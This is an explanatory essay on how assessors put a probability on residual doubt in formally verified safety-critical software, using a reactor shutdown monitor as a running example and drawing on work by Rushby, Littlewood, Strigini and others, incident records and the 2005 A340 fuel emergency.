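# Quantifying residual doubt in formally verified systems

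## What a proof about a system leaves in doubt

Formal verification is the use of machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a model of a computer system meets a formal statement of what the system must do. It is best suited to small, safety-critical software, such as the software in equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A proof covers every case the mathematics allows for, including combinations no tester would have thought of, whereas a test checks one case at a time. A verified system can still fail, because the statement of what it must do may be mistaken, the real system may differ from the model, or the software that checked the proof may contain a bug. The assessor, who decides whether the system is fit for use, therefore still has some doubt after the proof is finished, and has to express that doubt as a probability because regulators usually state safety targets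 as probabilities.

### What the proof is about

A large, complicated controller might run an industrial plant that can overheat, and it should bring the plant back to safety when something goes wrong. As a backup, a small program called a shutdown monitor reads a few sensors and cuts the power if the readings leave a safe range. The engineers have formally verified the monitor but not the controller, which is far too big.

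*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a similar arrangement at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, the secondary system is much simpler and hard-wired, and either can shut down the reactor. Galois' *Demonstrating Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Power Plant Systems* describes a more recent, related system, a demonstration reactor trip system with formally assured hardware that the company developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

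Four things go into the monitor's proof:

- The *model* is a mathematical description of the monitor. It may be an outline of the algorithm, or it may go all the way down to the executable code.
- The *specification* is the formal statement of what the monitor must do. It might require that whenever two of three temperature readings exceed 350 degrees, the shutdown signal goes out within a tenth of a second.
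- The *environment model* is the set of assumptions about everything else: that the sensors are accurate to within a degree, that the processor carries out its instructions properly, that nobody has disconnected the power switch.
- The *proof checker*, or kernel, is the program whose acceptance of the proof everyone takes as final.

When the checker accepts, the engineers can conclude that if the surroundings behave as the environment model assumes, the model of the monitor meets the specification.

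Any of the four can be wrong without affecting the proof. Suppose the safe temperature falls as the pressure rises, but nobody told the engineers. The proof still succeeds, because the checker compares the model with the specification, not with the needs of the plant. Rushby (2007) points out in *What Use is Verified Software?* that systems built on correct programs fail this way, because the programs are correct with respect to inadequate properties. (Conversely, a satisfactory system can contain an incorrect program if the rest of the system shields it from the circumstances that would expose its faults.) Contradictory assumptions are worse than a wrong limit. Anything can be proved from them, so the proof is no evidence that the system is safe.

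The model can also differ from the running monitor in more ordinary ways. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, mentions the square root, which is exact in mathematics but rounded on a chip. More generally, there is a gap between the most detailed description that the engineers analysed and the code that the machine executes, and translating by hand from one to the other can introduce faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, see two problems with proofs, error in the proof itself and mismatch between the formal description and the real world, and regard the mismatch as more fundamental. Bridge designers also face a mismatch between model and reality, and they build in a margin by treating everything uncertain as a little extra load. Software has no clear equivalent of load to which such a margin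 could be added.

The remaining source of doubt is the proof checker. Theorem provers are complex programs, often more complex than the software under study, and a prover is *unsound* if it can accept a proof of a false statement. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an assessor who learns that a proof is erroneous learns nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very high or very low. The monitor may work perfectly well even if its proof is wrong.

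### Why the targets are numbers

Engineers measure risk as the severity of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood, so the worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be. Expressing risk as a number also lets them divide the total acceptable risk among a machine's parts. For equipment that works continuously, such as an autopilot, they express likelihood as a *failure rate*, usually per hour. For equipment that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as the shutdown monitor, they use the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed.

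Software can be given a failure probability because the circumstances that trigger its bugs arise by chance. Software does not wear out, and a bug is present from the start and gives the same wrong result whenever those circumstances occur. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, treats the surroundings as a source of randomly arriving inputs, so failures arrive at random too. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 in ten hours. To keep its chance of failure over that time to one in a billion (10⁻⁹), p can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

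The figure 10⁻⁹ comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". Under the guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration, this means that nobody anticipates such a failure during the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type, or in numbers, an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Rushby shows how the words lead to the number. Take a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

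100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Now suppose that safety analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each of ten subsystems, a hundred in all. If the fleet is to get through its 10⁷ hours without one, each condition has a budget of about

1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority originally derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour differently, for Concorde and the rules that followed. It started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave 10⁻⁷. It then divided this by an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions to get 10⁻⁹ for each.

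Both derivations use a round guess of a hundred conditions, and the result is less firm than it looks. If all hundred were exactly at the limit, the fleet in the example would suffer an average of one catastrophe in its lifetime, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The FAA says its figures are aids to engineering judgment, not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

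Other industries have set targets of the same order or stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour. Their retrospective on that paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), adds two nuclear targets for the probability of failure on demand: 10⁻⁷ for the protection system at Sizewell B, and 10⁻⁹ for the protection system of a reactor then proposed for Britain.

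### How far testing reaches

The obvious way to support such a figure is to run the system and count failures. A tester can give the monitor simulated demands, drawn at random with the frequencies they have in real use (the *operational profile*). A monitor with a true pfd of 10⁻⁴ would handle 30,000 of these demands without failing only about one time in twenty, so a failure-free run of that length is decent evidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. At one demand a minute, the run takes three weeks. Equally strong evidence for 10⁻⁹ takes three billion demands, or about 5,700 years at the same rate. Rushby estimates that the lowest pfd random testing can support in practice is about 10⁻⁴.

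Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for a system that runs continuously. Their target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With n copies tested at once, the expected time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰/n hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
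| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies of a system. The often-quoted figure of 114,000 years is the time ten copies would need to test a target of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour. The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ *per hour* is ten times looser but would still take ten copies about 11,400 years to test, so neither test is possible. Stopping at the first failure also gives a very unreliable estimate, and a reasonably reliable one would take even longer.

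Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same place by asking what a spotless record is worth. They imagine an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours of observation therefore give even odds of a thousand more, and even odds of a billion more require a billion hours of observation. An observer can do better only by bringing in a very strong belief from elsewhere. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed before the test that the system would run for a million hours without failing.

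Fixing bugs as they turn up does not close the gap. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so each later repair improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose by a factor of nearly twelve. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to the bug histories of six experimental programs and extended it to the point where each would meet the 10⁻⁹ target. On this trend, finding just the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and they offer it as a favourable case for the method.

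These limits depend on the system. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They consider such systems untypical and the test speeds optimistic. A shutdown monitor that receives few demands is closer to this favourable case than a flight computer is. In their 2011 retrospect, Littlewood and Strigini deny ever having set a fixed lower limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though others often credit them with one, and they accept that fast, cheap computers now allow very long simulated campaigns. But the tester then has to trust the apparatus that generates the demands and the *oracle*, the means of telling a right answer from a wrong one. If the oracle shares the specification's mistake, even a billion passed tests are weak evidence that the program is right.

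### A probability on one side, a yes or no on the other

Nobody can measure the required failure rates directly, so certifiers assess how developers build the software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and allows "development assurance" instead, a disciplined process for catching errors in requirements, design and code. DO-178B, the 1992 guideline for airborne software, sets 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 for "hazardous" and 66 for "catastrophic". These categories correspond to failure rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby asks why meeting eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable, and why adding one more, a stricter kind of test coverage, should do so again. The guideline does not explain how meeting objectives about correctness achieves a target failure rate.

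A successful proof shows that the model meets the specification in every case, so it is hard to combine with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, which allows for some failures. Rushby combines them by using probability to express confidence in the evidence for each. An assessor might be 95% confident that the tests support a pfd of 10⁻³, and 99.9% confident that a formal analysis has ruled out a certain kind of error altogether.

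This rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty, which Littlewood and Rushby explain with a coin. A person who knows the coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and which no amount of study removes. A person who does not know whether the coin is fair has *epistemic* uncertainty, or incomplete knowledge about the world, and can reduce it by tossing the coin many times. In the plant, which demand comes next is a matter of chance, but uncertainty about the controller's true pfd is epistemic, because the pfd is a fixed number that the assessor does not know exactly. Doubt about the monitor's proof is mostly epistemic too, since the monitor's specification is already right or wrong when it goes into service. If the specification is wrong, chance affects only when a demand exposes the mistake.

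An assessor sets all this out in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the concern is specifically safety, engineers call it a safety case, and many industries require one before a hazardous system can operate. A proof is seldom the only evidence. The case usually also includes test results and operating records, which come with probabilities.

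In the running example, suppose that tests and operating experience support a pfd of 10⁻³ for the controller, so on one demand in a thousand it fails to make the plant safe and the monitor has to act. Sizewell B's primary system had to meet the same figure, while the protection system as a whole needed 10⁻⁷. If the plant has a similar overall target, the monitor must reduce the pfd by a further factor of ten thousand. Taking the proof at face value would mean a pfd of zero for the monitor, and therefore for the whole plant, which no regulator would believe. Ignoring the proof would discard the best evidence there is about the monitor. The assessor needs a figure in between, the probability that the monitor is not perfect, where "perfect" means never failing in the ways that matter. The assessor also needs an argument for combining that probability with the controller's 10⁻³.

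In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that no such problems existed yet. In 2011 they reported that verification tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such data would help to settle whether a proof can give that level of assurance for the monitor.

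## Stating the claim and dividing the doubt

Before quantifying doubt about the shutdown monitor, the assessor has to decide whether the claim is that the monitor rarely fails, that it is correct, or that it is perfect. A proof supports these three claims to very different degrees.

### Rare failure, correctness and perfection

A claim of rare failure states that the pfd is below some bound, such as 10⁻⁴. Tests can support such a claim directly, down to the lowest bound that testing can demonstrate, but a proof is poorly suited to supporting it. For example, nothing in the monitor's proof favours a bound of 10⁻⁴ over one of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹.

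Correctness means that the monitor meets its specification, which is exactly what a proof can establish. But if the specification is wrong, the plant can overheat even though the monitor is correct.

A system has the property of *perfection* if it never fails in a way that matters, however long it stays in service. Failures are judged by their effects rather than against a written specification, since people can recognise that a plant has overheated without consulting one. As Rushby notes, perfection therefore includes a judgment that the requirements are the right ones. But perfection is weaker than correctness in one respect, because Littlewood and Rushby reserve the word for the absence of critical failures, whereas detailed requirements usually cover much more. A monitor that always cuts the power when it should, but records the wrong time in its log, is incorrect and may still be perfect.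 The word also covers only design faults, so a perfect monitor can stop working because a component burns out.

Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, observed that a person might believe that a system has a failure rate of zero yet never believe that it has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even though zero is the stronger claim. Littlewood (2002), in *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*, explained that the two claims need different kinds of argument. A claim of perfection can rest on the logical argument that the program is extremely simple and that engineers have formally specified and verified it. Anyone who claims 10⁻⁹ seems to concede that the program has faults, presumably because it is too complex to be free of them, and then has to show that these faults have almost no effect, which would take an impractical amount of testing.

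Since nobody can be certain that a system is perfect, the assessor states a *probability of imperfection*, the chance that at least one possible demand would make the system fail. Rushby suggests picturing all the programs that comparable teams, using comparable methods, might have written for the same job. The probability of imperfection is the chance that a program picked at random from this collection is imperfect. (Whether an imaginary collection can give the number a real meaning is a separate problem.)

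Littlewood made the proposal with Sizewell B in mind. The case for its protection system assigned a pfd of 10⁻³ to the complex primary system and 10⁻⁴ to the simple secondary one, which multiply to the required 10⁻⁷. Multiplying is valid only if the two systems fail independently, which nobody could assume. The defence was that 10⁻⁴ was so pessimistic for such simple equipment that it made up for any tendency of the systems to fail together. Littlewood objected that this argument trades off two different things, reliability and dependence, without anyone knowing how much dependence there is.

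Littlewood's alternative was to claim a probability of 10⁻⁴ that the secondary system is imperfect, and to assume pessimistically that an imperfect secondary fails whenever the primary does. The arithmetic is the same, but the independence it needs is easier to believe, because whether the primary fails on a particular day has little to do with whether someone made a mistake in the secondary's proof. Littlewood conceded that a probability of perfection cannot be measured directly. A probability of failure on demand (pfd) can in principle be measured, but assessors seldom do so even for safety-critical systems, and they rely on expert judgment there too.

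### From imperfection to failure

The link between a proof and a failure probability takes one line of algebra. A system is either perfect or imperfect, so on a randomly chosen demand

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect system does not fail, which makes the first product zero. What remains is

P(fails) = P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect).

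If the monitor has one chance in a thousand of being imperfect, and an imperfect monitor would fail on one demand in a hundred, the chance of failure on the next demand is 10⁻⁵. The assessor will rarely know the second figure, because it depends on a mistake that nobody has found. Setting it to 1 gives the inequality. This is very pessimistic, since a monitor that failed on every demand would fail its first test.

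The conventional approach to reliability makes the opposite simplification by assuming the system is imperfect and estimating only how often it fails. In *What Does V&V Actually Achieve?*, a set of slides on verification and validation, Rushby points out that any probability of imperfection below 1 would improve on that estimate.

The derivation does not work if "is perfect" is replaced with "has a valid proof". Littlewood and Rushby considered and rejected this substitution because a system with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, so the first product would no longer be zero. The proof is evidence about the probability of imperfection, which the formula uses.

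This also gives a partial answer to Rushby's question about airborne software, where guidelines require more verification work for software that must fail less often. *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini) suggests that the extra work should make an assessor more confident that the software has no faults. Greater confidence lowers the bound on the chance of failure. That explains why more work should help, but not why eight more objectives should make failure a hundred times less likely. A companion paper, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014), proposes to test the theory experimentally.

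### Statistics against evidence of perfection

Engineers had argued for years over which kind of evidence should count. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) called the two sides "statistical" and "perfectionist". The statistical side wanted failure rates inferred from realistic testing or operation. The perfectionists looked to good development practice, inspections and proofs for convincing signs that the software had no defects.

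Both approaches had a problem. Test results mean little if the test inputs do not resemble those of real use, which is hard to judge in advance, and engineers have found bugs in many programs that had been checked very rigorously. Industry mostly sided with the perfectionists without saying so. Its standards prescribed methods for avoiding defects and gave statistical evidence a marginal role or none. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, which they call limited, the people who approved life-critical software thought of an extra verification step as raising the chance that the software had no dangerous defects, rather than as lowering its failure rate.

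Bertolino and Strigini joined the two positions by asking a question that matters to both: how likely is the system to get through its whole service life without failing? Write P for the probability of perfection and θ for the pfd of the system if it is faulty. Over T independent demands,

P(no failure in T demands) = P + (1 − P) × (1 − θ)ᵀ.

The statistical side in effect sets P to zero, which leaves (1 − θ)ᵀ, and this shrinks towards zero as demands accumulate. The perfectionists drop the second term and keep P, which does not depend on the length of service. Each omits something that could only raise the answer, so both results are conservative, and the assessor can use the higher one.

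Which one is higher depends mostly on T. Bertolino and Strigini worked out the statistical answer for three kinds of system:

| System | Demands in service | No failure if pfd = 10⁻³ | No failure if pfd = 10⁻⁷ | No failure if pfd = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
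| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

In every row, a 90% probability of perfection guarantees at least a 90% chance of no failure. For the airliners, this is a better chance than a pfd of 10⁻⁷ per flight would give, and that pfd is already far too low for testing to demonstrate. For the cars, it is better than even a pfd of 10⁻⁹ would give.

The shutdown monitor resembles the reactor system, for which modest testing does well without a proof. The main reason for claiming that the monitor may be perfect is therefore the plant's target of 10⁻⁷, rather than lifetime survival. The controller cannot reach that target alone, and two ordinary pfds cannot reach it without an unbelievable assumption of independence. Even so, a probability of imperfection is a much stronger claim than a pfd of the same size. Over 60 demands, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ gives a 0.6%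 chance of at least one failure, while a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴ gives at most a 0.01% chance.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a probability of perfection has a practical advantage over a pfd. It still applies when the monitor moves to another plant, provided that the range of possible demands and the required responses are the same. A pfd has to be recalculated because it depends on how often each kind of demand occurs.

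But a probability of perfection doesn't indicate how unreliable the system would be if it were imperfect. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic faults, which on their reading satisfies the rule that nobody should anticipate such a failure in the life of the fleet. If, in the remaining 10% of cases, the software would fail on one flight in a hundred, hardly anyone would accept it. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was delivered with a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission and that a single realistic test would have exposed. They conclude that an assessor needs statistical evidence even when the argument for perfection is the stronger one.

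Bertolino and Strigini were also cautious about how high P could be. They thought it could plausibly exceed 90% for a few lines of code that people have checked with great care and that do something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold and outputting yes or no. They thought the same of a claim limited to particular kinds of failure that a proof rules out. The shutdown monitor fits both descriptions. Yet a 90% probability of perfection leaves a 10% probability of imperfection, a thousand times larger than the 10⁻⁴ in Littlewood's example. To justify a high figure, they wanted statistics on how often similar formal methods had missed defects in similar problems. Nobody was collecting these in 1998, and in 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledged that general evidence about how well development methods work was still not widely available.

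### Nearly perfect

Some assessors may prefer a slightly weaker claim. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, call a system *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is below some threshold ε, chosen so small that the system will probably behave like a perfect one for its whole life. Their example is a reactor protection system expected to face two demands a year for 50 years. For 99% confidence of no failure in those 100 demands, ε should be about 10⁻⁴.

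The weaker claim is preferable when the assessor wants to learn from a record of failure-free running. A perfect monitor would produce such a record, but a monitor with a minute pfd very likely would too, and no realistic amount of running can distinguish them. The record can therefore support a claim that covers both possibilities. In earlier work on strict perfection, Zhao and colleagues found that under the most pessimistic assumptions, confidence in perfection did not rise even after an infinite run of successes. Strigini and Povyakalo met the same difficulty with evidence from older products, because an assessor can know that an old product survived close scrutiny and ran for years without trouble, but not that it had no faults.

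Claiming quasi-perfection instead of perfection adds a term to the bound. If q is the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, its chance of failure on a demand is at most q + ε(1 − q), because even a quasi-perfect monitor may fail with probability ε. The threshold ε also has to suit the target. An ε of 10⁻⁴ may be small enough for a system on its own, but it is too large for a plant that needs 10⁻⁷, since the few demands on which a quasi-perfect monitor fails could be the same ones on which the controller fails. The plant would need an ε well below 10⁻⁷. Strict perfection is the simpler claim when the evidence is mainly a proof, and quasi-perfection suits a monitor with a long operating record.

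### Objections to verification, and Rushby's list

Some critics doubted that proofs could raise anyone's confidence in a program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process: colleagues read the proof, retell it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. They describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs. Neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof, and the evidence favoured the Americans only after a third group produced another proof supporting their result. They argued that program verifications are too long and unreadable to go through a comparable process, so people must either believe them blindly or not believe them.

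In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, that even a flawless proof concerns abstract objects such as program texts and cannot establish how a physical machine will behave. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) recalls Fetzer's article as claiming that program verification is impossible and that the US government should stop paying for it. Ladkin thinks the impossibility claim is easy to refute, because one step of logic proves that any program meets a specification that is true whatever the program does. This refutes the literal claim but does not address the gap between text and machine. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted that verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics. The remaining dispute was over how far such mathematics supports a prediction about a machine.

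Rushby replied in 2009 that most people who verify programs were unmoved by Fetzer because they already knew the hazards. They lacked a proportionate way to respond, and could only make heroic efforts to remove every hazard or ignore them. Engineers who treat each hazard as a contribution to the probability of imperfection need to reduce the hazards only as far as the system's accepted level of risk requires.

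Rushby's list divides the doubt as follows:

| Hazard | Rushby's assessment | Suggested probability |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are wrong | Outside the sum | None given |
| The formal statements contradict one another | Engineers can eliminate it | None needed |
| The formal statements are consistent but wrong | Greatest concern | 10⁻⁴ |
| The formal analysis has gaps | Next greatest | 10⁻⁴ |
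| The verification tools are unsound | Least concern | 10⁻⁵ or smaller |

The residual doubt does not include contradictions among the assumptions, because engineers can rule these out by technical means, mainly by finding a mathematical structure in which all the assumptions are true.

Rushby ranks consistent but wrong statements first, based on his own experience. The engineers may know that any two high readings out of three should trigger a shutdown, yet write a formula that requires all three. The proof then succeeds but doesn't establish what they think it does. Rushby adds that non-specialists have better intuitions about programs than about formal specifications, so such mistakes are easy to miss.

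Gaps arise where one tool's work ends before another's begins, or where the proof covers the algorithm but not the code that runs. Unsound tools come last, although outsiders usually worry about them most. All the major verification systems had contained flaws, but Rushby knew of no case in which a false result had come into wider use.

The figure of 10⁻⁴ for wrong statements applies if engineers have challenged the statements thoroughly, for example by trying to prove things that should follow from them and to refute things that should not. The 10⁻⁴ for gaps depends on testing and other scrutiny. The 10⁻⁵ for tools depends on using a trusted or verified proof checker, or several different checkers.

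### Adding the doubts

The assessor adds these figures because a single flaw is enough to invalidate the argument. If the formal statements are wrong, a sound proof checker does not correct them. Multiplying the figures would give the probability that everything went wrong together, which is much too small. The probability that at least one thing has gone wrong is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, even when the flaws are related. Hurried engineers might both misstate the specification and leave gaps in the analysis, but such a connection can only bring the true figure below the sum.

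Rushby's figures give

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The three figures were meant to fit a budget of 10⁻⁴. Rushby imagines a two-channel system whose ordinary channel has a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, and suggests requiring a similar probability of imperfection from the verified channel, for an overall 10⁻⁸. He allots about 10⁻⁵ of the verified channel's budget to the tools and the rest to wrong statements and gaps, which leaves 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for each of those two hazards. But he then calls a figure "on the order of" 10⁻⁴ feasible for each, so the total is about twice the budget. The later slides repeat both the budget and the three figures. "On the order of" easily allows for a factor of two, but an assessor who needs 10⁻⁴ cannot get it from these numbers.

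The sum is conservative in one respect, because the argument can be flawed even when the monitor is not. Rushby reports that other people found mistakes in some of his specifications, but that none invalidated the theorems he had claimed.

The larger weakness is that the figures are not based on a count of past errors. Rushby ranks the hazards from experience and says he cannot suggest specific contributions for them, then offers the three figures as ones an assessor could plausibly assign. Littlewood and Rushby, drawing on the same analysis in 2012, consider any probability of imperfection from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible. They use 10⁻² in their worked example because nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. The total of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ is close to the optimistic end of that range.

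Errors in some figures affect the total more than errors in others. Correcting a tenfold underestimate would raise the total to 3 × 10⁻⁴ if the error were in the figure for the tools, and to 1.1 × 10⁻³ if it were in the figure for wrong statements. An assessor with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the formal statements and the gaps.

The sum excludes wrong requirements, although Rushby considers them the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. One reason is that they are not specific to formal verification, since a team that only tested its software could have the same wrong requirements. The other is that a small backup monitor takes its requirements directly from the safety case for the whole system. If the safety case is wrong about when the plant is in danger, the error undermines the controller and the plant's certification as well as the monitor.

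These are good reasons to account for the doubt elsewhere, but they do not remove it. By Rushby's own definition, a perfect system has the right requirements, so 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ is only part of the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby account for the rest with a separate *common-cause doubt*, C, the probability set aside for errors that would make both channels fail at once.

For the shutdown monitor, Rushby's figures will serve as a provisional estimate. The plant needs the monitor to reduce the controller's pfd of 10⁻³ by a factor of ten thousand. If the two numbers can be multiplied, as Littlewood proposed, the result is

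10⁻³ × 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁷,

about twice the target of 10⁻⁷. The value that Littlewood and Rushby suggest for C is 10⁻⁵, nearly fifty times larger than this product. On these figures, a mistake in the requirements is a much greater threat to the plant than everything that could be wrong with the monitor's proof.

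## Estimating the chance that the requirements or the specification are wrong

Engineers can get the monitor's specification wrong by misunderstanding what the plant needs or by writing a formula that doesn't match what they intended. Rushby's estimate of 10⁻⁴ covers only mistakes in the formula, and it comes from experience rather than a count. Others have counted failures caused by bad requirements, and researchers have recently begun to measure how often AI systems mistranslate statements into formal language. Both measurements are useful to an assessor, but neither gives the probability that a particular specification is wrong.

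### What the failure records contain

Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied the software errors engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to a 2017 summary of Lutz's 1993 paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Requirements were the most common source. Engineers caught these errors before the spacecraft went into service, so the counts exclude the errors that remained, which matter more to an assessor.

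In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) analysed 463 anomaly reports from the testing of two Mars rovers and nearly 200 reports of critical in-flight anomalies on seven earlier spacecraft. Of the 218 testing reports that concerned flight software, 46 (21%) involved missing or incomplete requirements. In flight, the figure was 11 out of 44 (25%). In four of those 11 cases, the software had to compensate for failed or degraded hardware, such as a damaged solar array. In the other seven, it had to handle events that nobody had foreseen, such as an outflow of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft. In seven further in-flight cases, the operators met a newly discovered requirement by changing a procedure instead of the software.

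The eleven software cases therefore mostly involved missing requirements rather than false ones. There was no requirement about debris because nobody had thought about it. A proof that the software met its existing requirements could not have revealed this omission.

For industrial equipment, the usual reference is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a review of control-system incidents by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the breakdown for 34 incidents:

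| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44% is 15 of the 34 incidents. Even if these were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. They are not a random sample, because the booklet is meant to raise awareness and uses cases in which engineers could have prevented an obvious defect. The analysis is also old, since HSE carried it over unchanged from the 1995 edition.

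*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by a National Research Council committee, cites a study of fatal accidents in which bugs, meaning code that does not meet its specification, accounted for only 3% of the failures due to software developers' mistakes. The committee calls errors in requirements "by far the largest class" of problems, but gives no count. It ranks poor design for human users second. Security flaws are an exception, according to the committee, because they are overwhelmingly in the code.

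It also quotes the US Food and Drug Administration, which attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls to faulty software. In 192 of the 242, software maintenance had introduced the defect. This figure and HSE's 20% for changes after commissioning are reasons to reassess the shutdown monitor whenever the plant changes. For example, a limit of 350 degrees that was right on the first day may be wrong after the operators switch to a different coolant.

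### The A340 fuel emergency

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power about eleven hours after takeoff. A few minutes later, another began to fail. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but it was in the wrong tanks. The pilots saved the second engine by opening valves that let the engines draw on each other's tanks. They landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

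*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, explains how this happened. Two identical computers shared the job of moving fuel into the tanks that feed the engines. Each computed its own "health level", and the one with the higher level took control. About eight hours before the first engine ran down, the computer in control lost its outputs, so its commands no longer reached the pumps and its warnings no longer reached the crew. It still stayed in control, probably because the other computer had an even lower health level.

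A separate unit also measured the fuel and could raise a low-fuel alarm. But the flight warning computer ignored that unit unless both fuel computers had failed, and its logic treated one of them as still working.

A hardware fault started the emergency, and the AAIB could not establish its cause. But the arrangements for coping with such a fault worked as their designers intended, so a proof that each program met its requirements would have succeeded. The selection rule left the computer with the higher health level in charge, and the warning rule suppressed an alarm that the designers considered redundant. Littlewood and Rushby trace both rules to one mistaken idea of what makes a fuel computer healthy. They suggest that the designers suppressed the separate alarm to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data.

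The certification rules had a similar gap. European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters but not on large aeroplanes, and the AAIB recommended extending the requirement to them. Littlewood and Rushby would also monitor how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have triggered a warning much earlier in the flight.

The incident also shows how much the published shares depend on who classifies the failures. Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a case of faulty requirements. The National Research Council blames "faulty logic in the software" for the failure to hand over control. An analyst who looked only at the first event in the chain could classify it as a hardware failure.

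Sometimes a requirement is only partly right, because the monitor cannot observe the danger itself and has to use a stand-in. *What Went Wrong?*, a book about industrial accidents, describes a low-pressure alarm that was supposed to show when a firefighting water supply had failed. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding.

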